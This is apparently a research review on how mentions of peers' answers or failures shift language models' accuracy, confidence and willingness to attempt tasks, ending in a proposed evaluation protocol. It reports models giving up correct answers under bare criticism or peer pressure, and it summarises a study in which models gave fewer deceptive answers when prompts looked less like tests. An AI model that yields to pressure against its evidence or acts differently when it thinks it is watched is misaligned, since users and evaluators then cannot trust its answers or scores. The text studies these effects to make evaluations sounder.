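A switch to a different wrong option doesn't count as conformity, so the conformity rate measures copying rather than general confusion. It averaged 13.3% when nobody had a group label. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each participant's group.

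| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green (arbitrary) | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The differences from 13.3% were statistically significant except for human majorities and majorities from the model's own family. The arbitrary colours had the largest effect, even though colour is unrelated to accuracy, so models weren't just giving more weight to better evidence. Ignoring the other group was always right in this experiment because the majority was always wrong. On questions a model can't solve alone, the same habit could make it reject a correct answer.

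Conformity also depended on how well a model could do the task. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. The six models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone conformed only 10.4% of the time.

Some of this conformity may be sensible, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting 10 of them right. If it follows the majority only where it guessed, it conforms on 10 of the 70 questions it answered correctly, or 14%. That is about the average Soffer and colleagues found, although the match doesn't show that the models they tested behaved this way.

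Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the average rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels. Having one participant give the right answer didn't lower the average rate (14.1%), whereas in Asch's experiments a single ally cut conformity to about 5.5%.

### Answers that change while confidence stays still

A drop in the model's confidence might reveal this kind of influence. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that can answer questions about images, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered open-ended questions about computer-generated scenes and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. It then saw either real answers from other models, one invented answer repeated by three supposed peers, or just a request for its final answer. The invented answer was wrong if the model's first answer had been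 right, and right otherwise.

Three identical wrong answers from invented peers made the models abandon 10 to 61 percentage points more of their correct answers than the simple request did. This control mattered because GPT-5.6 Sol dropped 12.8% of its correct answers even when nobody disagreed. Real peer answers did much less harm, adding at most 15 points. But real peers sometimes agree with a correct answer, so this difference isn't only due to the invented peers' unanimity.

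Mean stated confidence moved by at most 0.079 for any model in any condition, and by less than 0.03 in 24 of the 30 combinations. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up 66% of its correct answers when three invented peers contradicted it, but its mean confidence over all questions in that condition rose from 0.917 to 0.951. The largest movement was also a rise, for Claude Sonnet 5 after it saw real peer answers. (For Gemini 3.8 Flash, only about half the replies had usable confidence figures.)

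A user who saw only the final answer and its confidence would therefore have little sign that peers had influenced it. But the model's beliefs can change even when its reported confidence stays steady, because the two figures can refer to different answers. If a model is 92% confident in answer A and later 95% confident in answer B, its confidence in A has fallen to at most 5%. To detect influence, researchers should compare the model's confidence in the *same* answer before and after it sees its peers' answers. They should also look at individual questions, since rises and falls can cancel out in the mean.

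Two experiments with repeated persuasion suggest that this would work. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tracked the probability that InternVL3-8B gave to the correct option while researchers presented misinformation. Among questions where the model never changed its answer, the share on which this probability was above 99% fell from 84.9% to 38.8% after four rounds. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that eventually changed their answers started with an average stated confidence of 4.2 out of 5, which declined in each round until they did.

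Some models' stated confidence barely changes, however. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL-2B's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across 19 image-quality conditions, including one where its accuracy was 22%. Its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Before testing a peer cue, researchers should check that a model states lower confidence on harder tasks. If it doesn't, a lack of change in stated confidence is weak evidence that the cue has no effect on the model.

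### Criticism without an answer

When peers disagree with a model, they imply that its answer is wrong and also supply an alternative. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated these two effects by asking Qwen2.5-7B a set of 200 trivia questions and then sending it different follow-up messages. The model initially got 119 questions right and 81 wrong.

| Follow-up message | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
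|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Criticism, no answer | 71 | 12 |
| Wrong answer, no criticism | 77 | 1 |
| Wrong answer with criticism | 30 | 0 |
| Right answer, no criticism | 10 | 57 |
| Right answer with criticism | 15 | 65 |

The model usually accepted the right answer whether or not criticism came with it, so its corrections came mostly from seeing the answer. But when told only "I think that's wrong", it abandoned 60% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Negative feedback can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even when it doesn't include another answer for the model to copy.

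This result is only indirect evidence about failure cues. The criticism was about an answer the model had already given and could abandon, while a failure cue comes before the model's attempt and is about another model's work.

Qwen's stated confidence was a poor guide here too. It fell by 0.16 after bare criticism, by 0.15 after criticism with the right answer, and by 0.10 even after a request to answer again. Tran also had the model judge whether its current answer was true or false, and the probability it gave to "true" was more revealing. This probability fell by 0.85 on average when criticism with a wrong answer had made the model drop a correct one. So the model seems to have adopted answers that it rated as probably false, which looks more like compliance than persuasion.

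### Learning from its own successes and failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut report the most detailed study of how a model's own record affects its decisions. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, warning them in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its forecast.

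Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better at these predictions, except in the Claude family, where they were less overconfident and tended to better distinguish the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in sequence, each for one programming task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts, solutions and outcomes stayed in the prompt.

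Barkan and colleagues used tasks that either all the models had solved or all had failed. They ran one series for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so every contract had an even chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. The expected profit on a contract is therefore:

expected profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

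A model that accepts every contract earns nothing on average, while one that chooses perfectly earns $0.50 per contract. Declining half the contracts at random also earns nothing on average, so being more cautious raises earnings only if the model can tell the two kinds of task apart.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer contracts as it gained experience, down to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its ability to discriminate between tasks didn't improve, so experience seems to have helped it use an ability it already had. A model that accepts nearly every contract doesn't use that ability. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but every model still forecast a success rate above 50%.

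The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own forecasts. Each accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, and all were risk-averse. For many of the larger models, acceptance rates fell much more than forecasts did. A failure cue could similarly have a small effect on stated confidence and a large one on willingness to attempt a task.

However, the instructions told the models to pay attention to contracts they had accepted and failed, because "this indicates that you were overconfident", so some of the added caution may come from following instructions rather than from learning. The main results also average over all histories, so they don't show whether a failure lowers confidence more than a success raises it. A model that declined a contract got no feedback on whether it could have done the task, so the most cautious models had the least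 feedback to learn from.

In the third experiment, models made a new forecast of their own success after every step of 499 software repair tasks, with up to 70 steps each. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Reasoning models did no better than the others. A model's own difficulties during a task therefore don't reliably lower its confidence, even though they are better evidence of whether it will succeed than another model's failure is.

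### Why a quoted failure can be repeated

An AI agent's prompt often includes a record of its own failures because the software that runs the agent keeps a transcript there. When a tool call fails, the transcript usually shows the call followed by an error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record stops a model from repeating the mistake.

The experiment used six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan took correct tool calls, such as a command to create a calendar event, and introduced typical mistakes, such as leaving out a required detail. The transcript then presented the faulty call as the model's own, with its error message. The measure was:

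corrective gain = log P(failed call before the record) − log P(same call after the record)

A positive gain means the record makes the mistake less likely, but the average gain was −17.38, or about −1.03 per token, so the record multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. When the models had only four possible calls to choose from, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. The models' most likely output matched the failed call token for token on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure.

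The 0% is partly a result of the design, since Gumaan, not the models, chose the mistakes. The models also varied widely around the 19%. The smallest repeated the call exactly on 43% of items, and two of the six never did.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The increase was still 83% as large, so most of it came from having the text of the call in the prompt, and the error message added only a little. In a second test with faulty programs, error messages slightly reduced repetition, but the effect of the text was far larger. An instruction not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of repeating them.

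In the closest test to a bare failure cue, Gumaan removed the faulty call and left only a note that attempt 1 had failed. For the two models tested, this lowered the log-probability of the faulty call by 18.6 on average, to about its level before the failure. Reporting the failure without quoting the call therefore had little effect on how likely the models were to make that mistake.

If the text matters more than who wrote it, quoting another model's wrong attempt should have a similar effect. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in much larger models in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions, mostly written by other models, and told them to check each one before solving the problem. The next table shows accuracy on small sets of hard competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

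| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | AIME 2024, one wrong draft | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |

Even when the draft was labelled as incorrect, accuracy still fell substantially on every benchmark shown except a test of general knowledge. On an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than their unaided solutions were. But Cheng and colleagues never told a model that another had failed without also showing it the draft, so their results can't separate the effect of reading the draft from the effect of being told about the failure. Gumaan's results do separate these effects, though for very small models.

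A model asked to fix the earlier program that miscounts the days in leap years might be told, "Another model failed this task." This suggests that the repair may be harder than it looks. The message "Another model treated every fourth year as a leap year, and failed" is more informative because it rules out one repair. But it also puts the wrong rule in the prompt, where the model may reuse it, so it could lower accuracy.

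### What carries over to a bare failure cue

A bare statement that other models failed contains no answer to adopt, so its effect can't be estimated from the 13% conformity rate, the 61-point loss of correct answers, or the drop in accuracy after a wrong draft.

If models give less weight to answers labeled as coming from another group, they may also give less weight to that group's failures. The comparison of own-family and rival-family cues suggested for studying stereotype threat would also test this.

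The finding that stated confidence stayed stable applies only partly here, because the models in Jawaid and colleagues' experiment were rating answers they had just given. A mention of failure could still lower a model's confidence before it tries to answer.

The contract experiment makes it plausible that mentioning another model's failure would make at least some models less willing to try. A model that ignores its own failures would probably ignore another model's too, since another model's failures are usually weaker evidence of what it can do. But we can't use the experiment to estimate the size of the effect, because its prompt included instructions on how models should interpret their failures.

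Gumaan's results with short failure notes are the best evidence that a bare report of failure won't steer a model toward a particular mistake, but they come from two tiny models and don't show that accuracy stays the same. When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on 24 tasks, replacing its failed calls with short descriptions cut exact repeats from 31% to 16% of failed actions. The model solved 33% of the tasks with the descriptions and 42% with the full transcript, but with so few tasks that difference is inconclusive.

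A direct test would compare a neutral prompt with three others: a statement that another model failed, that model's wrong attempt without comment, and the same attempt labeled as a failure. If the tested model had to answer every question and its accuracy fell only when the prompt included the attempt, copying would be the likely cause. Researchers should also count how often the tested model gives the same wrong answer under each prompt, including the neutral one, because models often make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers.

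## Keeping competence cues out of evaluation prompts

An evaluation can accidentally include mentions of other models' failures. These may appear in the system prompt, the task introduction, search results, or another agent's notes. If they change the score, an evaluator could mistake their effect for a difference in ability.

### Where cues come from

Benchmark developers like to show that current models fail their questions. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) describes 607 mathematics problems "specifically designed to induce failures in state-of-the-art large language models". The announcement of open problems in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, says that mathematicians "have tried and failed to solve" them. These descriptions are for human readers, but they become cues if a developer pastes them into the prompt or the model finds them online.

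Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt for the benchmark's other problems. The prompt begins, "You will be solving a challenging mathematics question." The word "challenging" describes difficulty and doesn't mention other models, though a model might reasonably infer from it that others have struggled.

System prompts can also mention a predecessor's failure. Willison (2025), in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, found a system prompt in a coding application with instructions to pretend to be an AI because "your predecessor was killed for not validating their work themselves". The prompt also included a promise of $1 billion for good work and a reference to a mother's cancer treatment, so any effect on the model would be hard to attribute to the mention of the predecessor's failure. An engineer at the company said the prompt was only for research and development and wasn't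 used in the product.

Agents that take over unfinished work often receive a failure cue because they need to know what failed. An example note to the next coding agent in *Handoff Debt* (2026) includes the line "targeted validation still fails on the edge case". Deleting that line would remove the cue, but also the most useful fact in the note.

Competence cues can also reach a model through web search. In *OpenFrontiers* (2026), agents without web access solved between 0 and 7 of 40 research problems that already had solutions. With live web access they solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. An agent that can find a solution could also find a leaderboard showing that every other model failed.

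A model acting as a judge may see an earlier score, which can lower the score it gives. The question that measures confidence can also contain a cue. For example, Barkan and colleagues included a warning about costly mistakes in their prompt, which might make a model more cautious regardless of how other models had performed.

### How much the surrounding text matters

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how review instructions affect six models' answers. The questions included 300 from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 300 from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ passages contain the answer. When a passage doesn't, the correct choice is "unknown".

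The models answered each question directly and through three chains, each with four model calls. The chains differed only in the strength of their instructions to look for bias (on BBQ) or misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). The table shows accuracy with direct prompting and with the weakest and strongest instructions.

| Model | BBQ, direct | BBQ, minimal | BBQ, strong | TruthfulQA, direct | TruthfulQA, minimal | TruthfulQA, strong |
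|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 89.3% | 79.7% | 90.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 93.0% | 87.7% | 69.0% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 89.3% | 66.7% | 83.7% | 79.7% | 90.0% |

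Strong wording lowered BBQ accuracy by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while the minimal chain changed it by less than 4 points. The number of calls therefore can't explain the large losses. But the minimal chain raised Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy by 10.3 points, so even mild additions can change scores. Gringras reports no significance tests for these results, and the 2.3-point BBQ loss is only about seven questions.

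Most of the BBQ loss came from passages that contained the answer. On these, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models seem to have become reluctant to answer, as they might after a failure cue. A test of forced accuracy should therefore not include "unknown" as an option, because reluctance to answer would be mistaken for a loss of ability.

Irrelevant text can also change how long a model thinks. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. On average, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after one unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

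The same experiments show that added text can raise a model's confidence without improving its work. Rodionov and colleagues took Qwen3-32B's nearly finished reasoning on mathematics problems and asked the model to rate its confidence with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. It gave the highest rating to 62.0% of these solutions with no added text, 68.0% with 128 tokens and 90.4% with about 16,000. A one-sentence peer cue would probably have a smaller effect, but a page of handoff notes might not, so the control for those notes should be another page of notes.

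In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried to remove signs that a prompt was a test. For each of 371 role-play prompts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven versions that sounded more natural. They then used a classifier that reads a model's internal activity to pick the version that looked most like ordinary use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

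However, the rewrites often changed the task. In one original prompt, Claude had to play an employee who wants to avoid blame, and a manager asked why a deadline was missed. In the rewrite, the employee asked Claude what to tell the manager. Claude gave an excuse in the first case and advised honesty in the second, but it may have done so because it was playing a character in one and giving advice in the other. Even after rewriting, only 26.4% of the prompts passed the classifier's threshold for ordinary use, up from 14.8%.

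### A protocol for testing peer cues

The test below independently varies the cue's direction, its source, and whether it is true. It starts with about 1,000 questions that have carefully checked answers. The tested model should solve roughly 60% of them, so that its accuracy and confidence have room to rise or fall.

For each question, the researcher also needs the results of a current rival, an older model and a human expert. *Too long; didn't solve* has suitable records for models, because each model tried every problem five times. It is better to use questions with consistent results, because a model that solved a question in two of five attempts can't simply be said to have failed it. Each source should have failed about half of the questions.

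Each question then appears with the following sentences, one at a time.

| Source | Failure cue | Success cue | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rival | "Another leading AI model failed this problem." | "Another leading AI model solved this problem." | "Another leading AI model received this problem." |
| Older model | "An AI model from 2024 failed this problem." | "An AI model from 2024 solved this problem." | "An AI model from 2024 received this problem." |
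| Human | "A human expert failed this problem." | "A human expert solved this problem." | "A human expert received this problem." |

The neutral sentences name the source because merely mentioning another model could have an effect. A tenth prompt has no added sentence, so comparing results with it tests whether the neutral sentences are neutral in practice.

An older model's failure is much weaker evidence than an equal rival's, so a model that treats the cues as evidence should respond less to it. If both failures have the same effect, the model is probably reacting to the word "failed" rather than to the strength of the evidence.

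Testing whether a cue's truth matters requires no extra prompts, because for each question and source, either the failure cue or the success cue is true and the other is false. But true failure cues will appear on harder questions than false ones, so the researcher should compare each cue with the neutral sentence on the same question. If the model uses the cues to judge individual questions, true cues should improve its discrimination and false ones should worsen it.

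Every prompt needs three separate conversations:

1. The model states its chance of solving the problem but doesn't attempt it. This measures prospective confidence.
2. The model may answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for passing. This measures willingness to attempt.
3. The model must answer. This measures forced accuracy, and the researcher also records the number of reasoning tokens.

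*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses different prompts for solving a problem, rating confidence, and doing both. Separate conversations keep the confidence question from influencing the solution. Using the same questions in each conversation also shows whether the model could have solved the ones it chose not to attempt.

The confidence prompt should be plain. The one in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model not to solve the problem, asks for a percentage, and asks the model to think about "possible failure modes". The last request is best left out here because it might draw attention to failure in every condition.

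Evaluations should also track replies that lack a usable confidence percentage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports how often each model gives one and sets a minimum rate of 80% for including a prompt. On a ten-option knowledge test, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, so a pilot should check for ceiling effects.

To guard against a result that depends on the word "failed", the researcher could write three versions of each sentence, such as "failed", "did not solve" and "got the wrong answer", and use each version on a third of the questions. This takes 30,000 conversations per model, and using every version on every question would take nearly three times as many. The researcher should fix the wordings in advance and report them all, because choosing among them afterwards can distort the result. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) reports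 that choosing the best restatement of each problem after seeing the results raised accuracy to between 80.0% and 86.4%.

Output limits can also distort forced accuracy. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), three Qwen models with the same output limit gave a usable answer in 88% of outputs on mathematics problems and 100% on ARC, an easier benchmark. If a failure cue makes a model reason for longer, a tight limit will lead to more missing answers. The limit should be generous, and the analysis should count missing answers as wrong but also report the result with them excluded. In one of Gringras's comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 1.6 points when missing answers were counted as failures but rose by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

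The researcher should run the conditions in random order and check which model answered. Gringras had to exclude 2,000 records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

### Paired analysis with McNemar's test

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions after a neutral sentence and again after a failure cue, with these invented results:

| | Right after failure cue | Wrong after failure cue |
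|---|---|---|
| Right after neutral sentence | 520 | 80 |
| Wrong after neutral sentence | 30 | 370 |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the questions whose result changed. If b is the number of losses and c the number of gains, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

McNemar's statistic here is (80 − 30)²/(80 + 30) = 2,500/110 ≈ 22.7. If the cue had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a difference this large would occur about twice in a million experiments. The 95% interval for the loss is roughly 3 to 7 points.

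With 200 questions, 16 losses and 6 gains would also give a net loss of 5 points. But the statistic would be only 10²/22 ≈ 4.5, and the interval would run from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. The usual approximation gives p = 0.033, while an exact calculation gives p = 0.052. With so few changed answers, the exact calculation is safer, and the researcher should choose it before seeing the results.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If a researcher treated the two sets of 1,000 answers as coming from different questions, the statistic would be about 5.1 instead of 22.7. When 11% of answers change, as in this example, a paired test needs about 2,160 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss, while an unpaired test needs 9,400 answers per condition.

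Some of the 80 losses may have happened without the cue, since some answers change between runs anyway. Gringras found an extreme case when software split questions into parts, had the model answer each part separately and then combined the answers. On factual questions about AI, 30.9% of results changed from right to wrong or the reverse, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. Running the neutral prompt twice would show how much change to expect without a cue.

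The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Gringras applied it to 1,528 cases in which a model could agree with a user's opinion. With the questions split into parts, models stopped agreeing in 241 cases and started agreeing in 176 (p = 0.0017). But five models answered the same questions, so the p-value may overstate the evidence, as Gringras acknowledges. A simple solution is to analyse each model separately. For a combined estimate, the researcher can repeatedly resample whole questions, keeping all the models' answers to each question together.

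Reporting each model's results separately also shows opposite effects that an overall figure can hide. Splitting up the same opinion questions made Claude Opus 4.6 resist the user's view 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 resist it 18.8 points more often, but the change across all five models was 0.4 points. A failure cue could likewise seem to have no effect if it discouraged one model and made another more careful.

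McNemar's test can also compare how often the model attempts a question. In the optional condition, each answer can be right, wrong or a pass, so the researcher can use Bowker's test, which extends McNemar's to three outcomes. Xiong and colleagues used it for honest answers, deceptive answers and refusals. Confidence and reasoning length aren't yes-or-no results, so the researcher should average their within-question differences.

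Six cues and four measures give 24 comparisons, of which about one would have p below 0.05 by chance. The researcher should therefore name one main comparison in advance, such as the effect of a current rival's failure on forced accuracy. Holm's correction, which Gringras used, suits the other comparisons. It first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, or about 0.002. The p-value from 1,000 questions would be below that threshold, but the one from 200 wouldn't.

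A cue can do harm even if a test finds no significant effect. Gringras set a margin of 2 percentage points and called an effect negligible only if its whole 90% interval was within that margin. If a cue changed 55 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right, the interval would be about ±1.7 points, and the effect would count as negligible. With 11 changes in each direction among 200 answers, the interval would be about ±3.9 points, so a 3-point effect would still be possible.

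### Neutral, encouraging or realistic prompts

Evaluators disagree about what to do with competence cues because some want to compare models, some want to know the most a model can do, and others want to predict how it will perform in use.

Removing competence cues makes sense when comparing models, because a cue that lowers one model's score by 2 points and another's by 22 can change their ranking, even if both see the same words. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five models the same 68 open mathematical conjectures, with one attempt and the same intended budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other models solved none.

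However, if a model gives up too easily on famous problems, a neutral prompt will measure its default behavior and may understate what a persistent user could get from the model. This is a serious error in a test for dangerous abilities, where an encouraging prompt is better because the evaluator wants to know whether *anyone* could make the model succeed.

Scores obtained this way are hard to compare. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. It solved five conjectures in total, but the work cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. They warn that the total of five "should not be read as a benchmark score". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) similarly describes a standard set-up for testing all models on its open problems, and plans for separate experiments that copy techniques from recent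 discoveries.

An encouraging prompt may also do little. Rodionov and colleagues tried a prompt asking for maximum reasoning effort. With no irrelevant text, it changed the three models' accuracy by at most 1.1 points. With the Shakespeare extract, it raised two models' accuracy by 2.7 and 3.9 points compared with the standard prompt, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.2 points. That model still reasoned about half as long as it did without the extract.

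Specific advice might help more than praise, though the evidence here is a single case. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes an AI system that spent eight hours on one approach to a research problem, then found an elementary proof within 15 minutes of a message that made it consider what kind of problem it faced. The paper recommends showing agents records of successful strategies as prominently as records of failure. Because specific advice supplies part of the method, a score that depends on it reflects the adviser's contribution as well as the model's.

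A model's best result shows only that it can do at least that well, because another prompt might do better. An evaluator comparing models' upper limits should search equally hard for a good prompt for each one, then test the chosen prompts on new questions.

An evaluation meant to predict performance in use needs realistic cues. A coding agent that will inherit failed work should be tested with the kind of notes it would get in practice, including errors about as often as real notes have them. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) takes a similar approach to research by supplying the context and earlier progress for each of 82 unsolved problems. A version without that context would be a cleaner test but less like a researcher's work.

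Realistic tests still need a comparison. *Handoff Debt* includes agents that receive the unfinished code without notes, and *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) recommends a condition with no handoff. These comparisons measure the value of the notes as a whole. To isolate the failure cue, a researcher could give two groups of agents the same error message and remaining work, but tell only one group that the previous agent had failed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* also recommends a graded measure of progress, because a success rate can't show a loss on tasks that agents seldom finish.

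Realistic test conditions can also hide what a model itself contributes. The agents in *OpenFrontiers* did far better with web access, but mostly by finding solutions that others had published. Allowing web access is fair when testing a research assistant, but it makes the results a poor measure of mathematical ability.

Xiong and colleagues argue that developers should base decisions about releasing a model on prompts that resemble real use, and should always report how the results differ from those on the original prompts. Reporting the difference is good advice for peer cues too. The neutral score is the better main result for most published comparisons because models react so differently to surrounding text. However, a developer deciding how to deploy a particular model should give more weight to the score from realistic prompts.

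### What to disclose

Readers can't judge these scores without knowing what the model saw. An evaluator should publish the complete prompt, including the system prompt, handoff notes and tool messages, and say whether any statement about other models was false. An evaluator who tried several prompts should also say how many they tried and how they chose among them.

Differences in testing can change scores substantially. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that OpenAI had reported 32% on FrontierMath where Epoch AI reported 11%. The budget, number of attempts, available tools and rule for missing answers therefore belong next to the score. Publishing results for each question under each prompt would also let others repeat the paired analysis.

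Accidental cues deserve the same treatment. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that their software showed GPT-6 Astra a misleading budget because it used another model's prices. When GPT-6 Astra had spent $300, the software showed about $160 spent and $140 left. They excluded a solution that had actually cost $405, but note that the model might have paced its work differently if the software had shown the true budget.

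### Beliefs that remain after editing the prompt

Even without a failure cue in the prompt, a model may associate a task with failure because of what it learned in training. Its training data may have included claims that AI systems fail at a certain kind of puzzle, or the model may recognise a benchmark from the style of its questions.

This also limits the paired test, which measures only what a cue adds to the model's existing beliefs. If a model already expects to fail, telling it that others failed may change nothing. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that beliefs about other models have no effect on the model's performance.

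Gringras provides some indirect evidence that knowledge about AI persists when the surrounding prompt changes. The models answered 500 questions about AI, such as whether they use a mechanism called self-attention. None of the three ways of organising the model calls significantly reduced any model's accuracy on these questions. But the questions test facts about AI rather than beliefs about competence, and many individual answers changed, so accuracy stayed stable partly because those changes offset each other.

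Telling the model to ignore reports of AI failures is a flawed solution because the instruction itself mentions those failures. A better test would present the same problem in its familiar form and in a form the model is unlikely to recognise. Restating a problem can change its difficulty, so the researcher should also restate some obscure problems in the same way. If restating helped much more with famous problems than with obscure ones, the famous problems' reputation would be a plausible cause.

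For a more direct test, a researcher could train one copy of a model on reports that AI systems fail at a type of task and another on matched reports that they succeed, without including any solutions. Both copies would then take the same test, with no mention of other models in the prompt. Any difference in their results would come from what they had learned about other models in training.
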